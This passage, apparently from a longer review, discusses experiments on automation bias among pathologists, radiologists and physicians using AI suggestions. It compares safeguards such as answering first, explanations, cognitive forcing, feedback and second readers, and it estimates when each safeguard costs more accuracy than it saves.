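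The researchers measured accuracy against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. They looked separately at the findings on which radiologists should disagree least. When the AI was wrong about these, accuracy was 66% among those who answered before seeing the AI's output and 62% among those who saw it from the start. When the AI was right, accuracy was 94% and 96%, respectively. With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance.

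Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion seems to have worked mainly because the AI then had little influence on the radiologists' answers. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Yet the published accuracies imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists resembled the stubborn expert in the earlier example more than the discerning one.

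They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful. Someone who has just committed to an answer may see little reason to reconsider it. The form may also have discouraged revision, because changing an answer meant going back through a list of 33 findings.

Answering first took no longer on average. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individuals varied so much that the true difference could be more than a minute in either direction.

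Participants in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each patch before seeing the software's estimate, but they did so at least two weeks earlier. They had no recent answer to defend, so the experiment didn't test this safeguard.

Answering before seeing the AI's result may also have a legal advantage. In a 2026 mock-jury study, jurors found the reader at fault less often when he or she had examined the images both before and after seeing the AI's result.

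### Explanations

The most accurate image-analysis programs don't show how they reach a result. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, note that even the developers often don't know why an algorithm gave a particular answer. Explanation techniques are meant to help, for example with a heatmap of the regions that influenced the result. If a pathologist sees that the software based a cancer diagnosis on a fold in the tissue, they have a reason to reject the diagnosis.

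*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans and Retzlaff, 2022) is the first study in digital pathology to combine measurements with interviews on how users deal with AI explanations. Pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations, but that doesn't show that these explanations help them catch errors. A clear, attractive heatmap could just as well make a wrong answer more convincing.

An explanation also can't help a pathologist who doesn't open it. In the mitosis experiment, readers could right-click on any suggestion to open a card with a heatmap, the AI's confidence, the likely stage of cell division and ten similar cells. They opened the cards for an average of 14.5% of suggestions and looked at them for about four seconds. Fourteen of the 29 AI users never opened one. Gu and colleagues think the readers felt pressed for time, although they had no time limit.

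Showing the explanation to everyone solves that problem but prevents researchers from measuring the explanation's effect. In the tumor cell experiment, whenever readers had the software's percentage, they also saw the example cells and could switch on the colored dots. No group saw only the percentage, so the experiment can't show whether these additions made readers more careful or more trusting. Researchers could test this by giving half the readers only the percentage and comparing how often each half was misled.

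Experience may determine which of the two happens. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice noticeably more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but that for a beginner, the explanation may itself "become part of the evidence that convinces them". This is plausible, but students also know less medicine, so they might have deferred just as much to advice without any explanation.

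### Making users think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the user has to reason about it. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried the idea on 199 online volunteers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

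In a quarter of the questions, the simulated AI failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a harmless one. Participants could catch the error by comparing the picture with the AI's list of recognized ingredients, much as a pathologist can notice a tumor cell that has no red dot.

The researchers tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before they saw it, and some had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and a simple explanation immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence.

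The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

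When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers compared with showing the suggestion immediately. Participants followed the wrong suggestion in 48% of cases with cognitive forcing and 64% without it. But compared with people who answered the same questions without AI, the share of correct answers was still nearly 50% lower with cognitive forcing and more than 80% lower with immediate suggestions.

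Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants with cognitive forcing also used correct suggestions slightly less. The three kinds of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than a click or a delay.

Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong, so asking users which design they prefer may be a poor way to choose one. However, average trust and preference ratings did not differ significantly between cognitive forcing and immediate suggestions. The results therefore don't show that people generally dislike cognitive forcing, although participants did find it more complex.

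Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't when performance was measured by the complete answer, which included the best replacement. Both groups improved by about 20 percentage points at identifying the main ingredient.

Pathologists have more to lose from a wrong answer than online volunteers paid $2.50, so they may check suggestions more carefully without prompting. They also have less time. A 30-second wait is three times the time limit per patch in the tumor cell experiment, and would add ten minutes over its 20 patches. Gu and colleagues warn that such delays can turn doctors against the software and lead them to reject good advice too. Rosbach and colleagues, in March 2026, did not test cognitive forcing but suggested that future research do so, particularly under time pressure.

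Some pathologists already do something similar by choice. Eight of the 29 AI users in the mitosis experiment kept the suggestions hidden most of the time and switched them on only briefly for each image. Even if these eight accepted fewer wrong suggestions, this wouldn't prove that hiding the suggestions helped, because people who choose to work this way may be more careful in general.

### Whether feedback cures reliance

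People might learn to distrust faulty software if they saw the results of following it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with physicians. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered.

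The classification was worthless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", and generally did not learn from the outcomes that the label meant nothing. At the end, they rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not notice this either.

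Part of the difficulty is that following the AI produces outcomes that seem to confirm it. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 20 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 10 of the 30 others. The table shows the expected recoveries.

| AI's label | Recoveries with the drug | Recoveries without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 14 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 30 |
| Barely sensitive | 7 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 11 of 30 |

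The "highly sensitive" patients recover more often only because more of them got the drug. To discover the error, the physician has to remember enough of the 60 cases to compare treated patients in this group with other treated patients.

All the physicians received feedback, so the experiment can't measure how much it helped. They might have followed the labels even more closely without it. But the experiment does show that this kind of feedback isn't enough to correct their reliance on the labels.

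Pathologists could receive more direct feedback. Counting the cells on a patch immediately shows that a suggestion of 40% was wrong, whereas a single recovery is weak evidence of whether a drug works. After the first round of Gu's mitosis experiment, readers got a report showing where their answers differed from the ground truth. But they had worked without AI in that round, so the report didn't cover any AI mistakes. A better test would show some pathologists which suggestions had been wrong, show others only their own errors, and then give both groups new images with new wrong suggestions.

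In routine work, laboratories seldom count every cell afterwards, and a missed mutation may never be discovered. Feedback would therefore have to come from training sets with known answers.

### Warnings, displayed uncertainty and training

Every reader in the mitosis experiment saw a highlighted on-screen warning to rely on their own judgment, modeled on the most serious safety warning for drugs in the United States. Its effect is unknown because there was no unwarned group for comparison. It didn't eliminate automation bias, since individual readers still gave up about a quarter of their correct answers after wrong advice. Readers also can't use a warning that never changes to identify which suggestions to doubt.

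A confidence score can in principle reduce uncritical acceptance of AI suggestions. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but these participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. In the larynx study, some pathologists accepted wrong predictions despite low confidence scores.

The software could instead withhold uncertain suggestions. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*, a 2025 review, lists abstention signals as one way to show pathologists the software's limits. In the larynx study, withholding uncertain suggestions would have removed the model's prediction for all six missed cancers. This would probably have done little harm, because the low-confidence predictions barely improved the pathologists' average agreement with the ground truth. But withholding doesn't help with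 confident mistakes, and pathologists who get used to abstentions may trust the remaining suggestions more, so a test would have to check for both problems.

Zhu and colleagues propose teaching pathologists AI's typical errors and strengths, which is more specific than the overall accuracy rate Meyer and colleagues gave their participants. A pathologist who knows that a program often mistakes inflammatory cells for tumor cells can check inflamed patches more carefully and accept the program's number elsewhere.

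The newsletter AI-Rx describes a test with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors. They worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. AI-Rx reports that the physicians anchored on the wrong suggestions despite their training, and concludes that the answer is better system design rather than better education.

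That conclusion goes too far because all 44 physicians had the training. The experiment shows that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice, but not how often they would have followed it without training. The larynx study leaves the same question open about its tutorial.

### When a safeguard costs more than it saves

Whether a safeguard improves accuracy depends on how often the software is wrong. In the veterinary experiment, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. With effects of that size, overall accuracy stays the same if the AI is wrong in a third of cases. The table compares the designs that researchers tested against an alternative. Effect sizes are not comparable between rows because the measures differ.

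| Design | Tested on | When the software is wrong | When the software is right | Break-even error rate | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three instead of one reader | 25 pathologists and trainees | 23 points more correct answers kept | 7 points more wrong answers corrected | None, since it helps in both cases | Two more readers |
| Answering first instead of seeing the AI immediately | 19 veterinary radiologists | 4 points more accurate | 2 points less accurate | About 33% | None measured |
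| Cognitive forcing instead of immediate suggestions | 199 lay volunteers | 19 points more accurate | About 5 points less accurate | About 21% | Up to 30 seconds per question |

Good pathology software is wrong far less often than this. The lung model that Guo and colleagues tested was wrong in 2.3% of readings, or 230 in every 10,000. If pathologists answered first, they would get about nine more of those 230 readings right but about 195 more of the other 9,770 wrong. Answering first would be worthwhile only if each correct answer gained mattered about 21 times as much as each one lost.

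These figures are rough, because the differences in the veterinary experiment are small and uncertain, and pathologists may behave differently. But they show why helping people reject wrong suggestions isn't enough to recommend a safeguard. An experiment in which half the suggestions are wrong can make cognitive forcing look excellent, even though it would lower accuracy in a laboratory with a reliable program.

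The vote avoids this trade-off, but few laboratories can have three pathologists read every slide. Laboratories could reserve the extra readers for cases in which the pathologist and the software disagree. For this to work, pathologists would have to record an answer before they see the suggestion. Otherwise, a pathologist who adopts a wrong suggestion agrees with the software, and the case never reaches a second reader.

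In the larynx study, pathologists disagreed with the model on 32% of slides even after seeing its predictions, so this rule might send a third or more of slides to a colleague. That is still much less work than two extra readings of every slide. The rule would not catch false confirmation, because a pathologist and a program that make the same mistake don't disagree. In the lung trial, such errors far outnumbered overturned diagnoses. To catch them, the laboratory would also have to send a random sample of cases where the two agree to a second pathologist, who reads them without seeing either answer.
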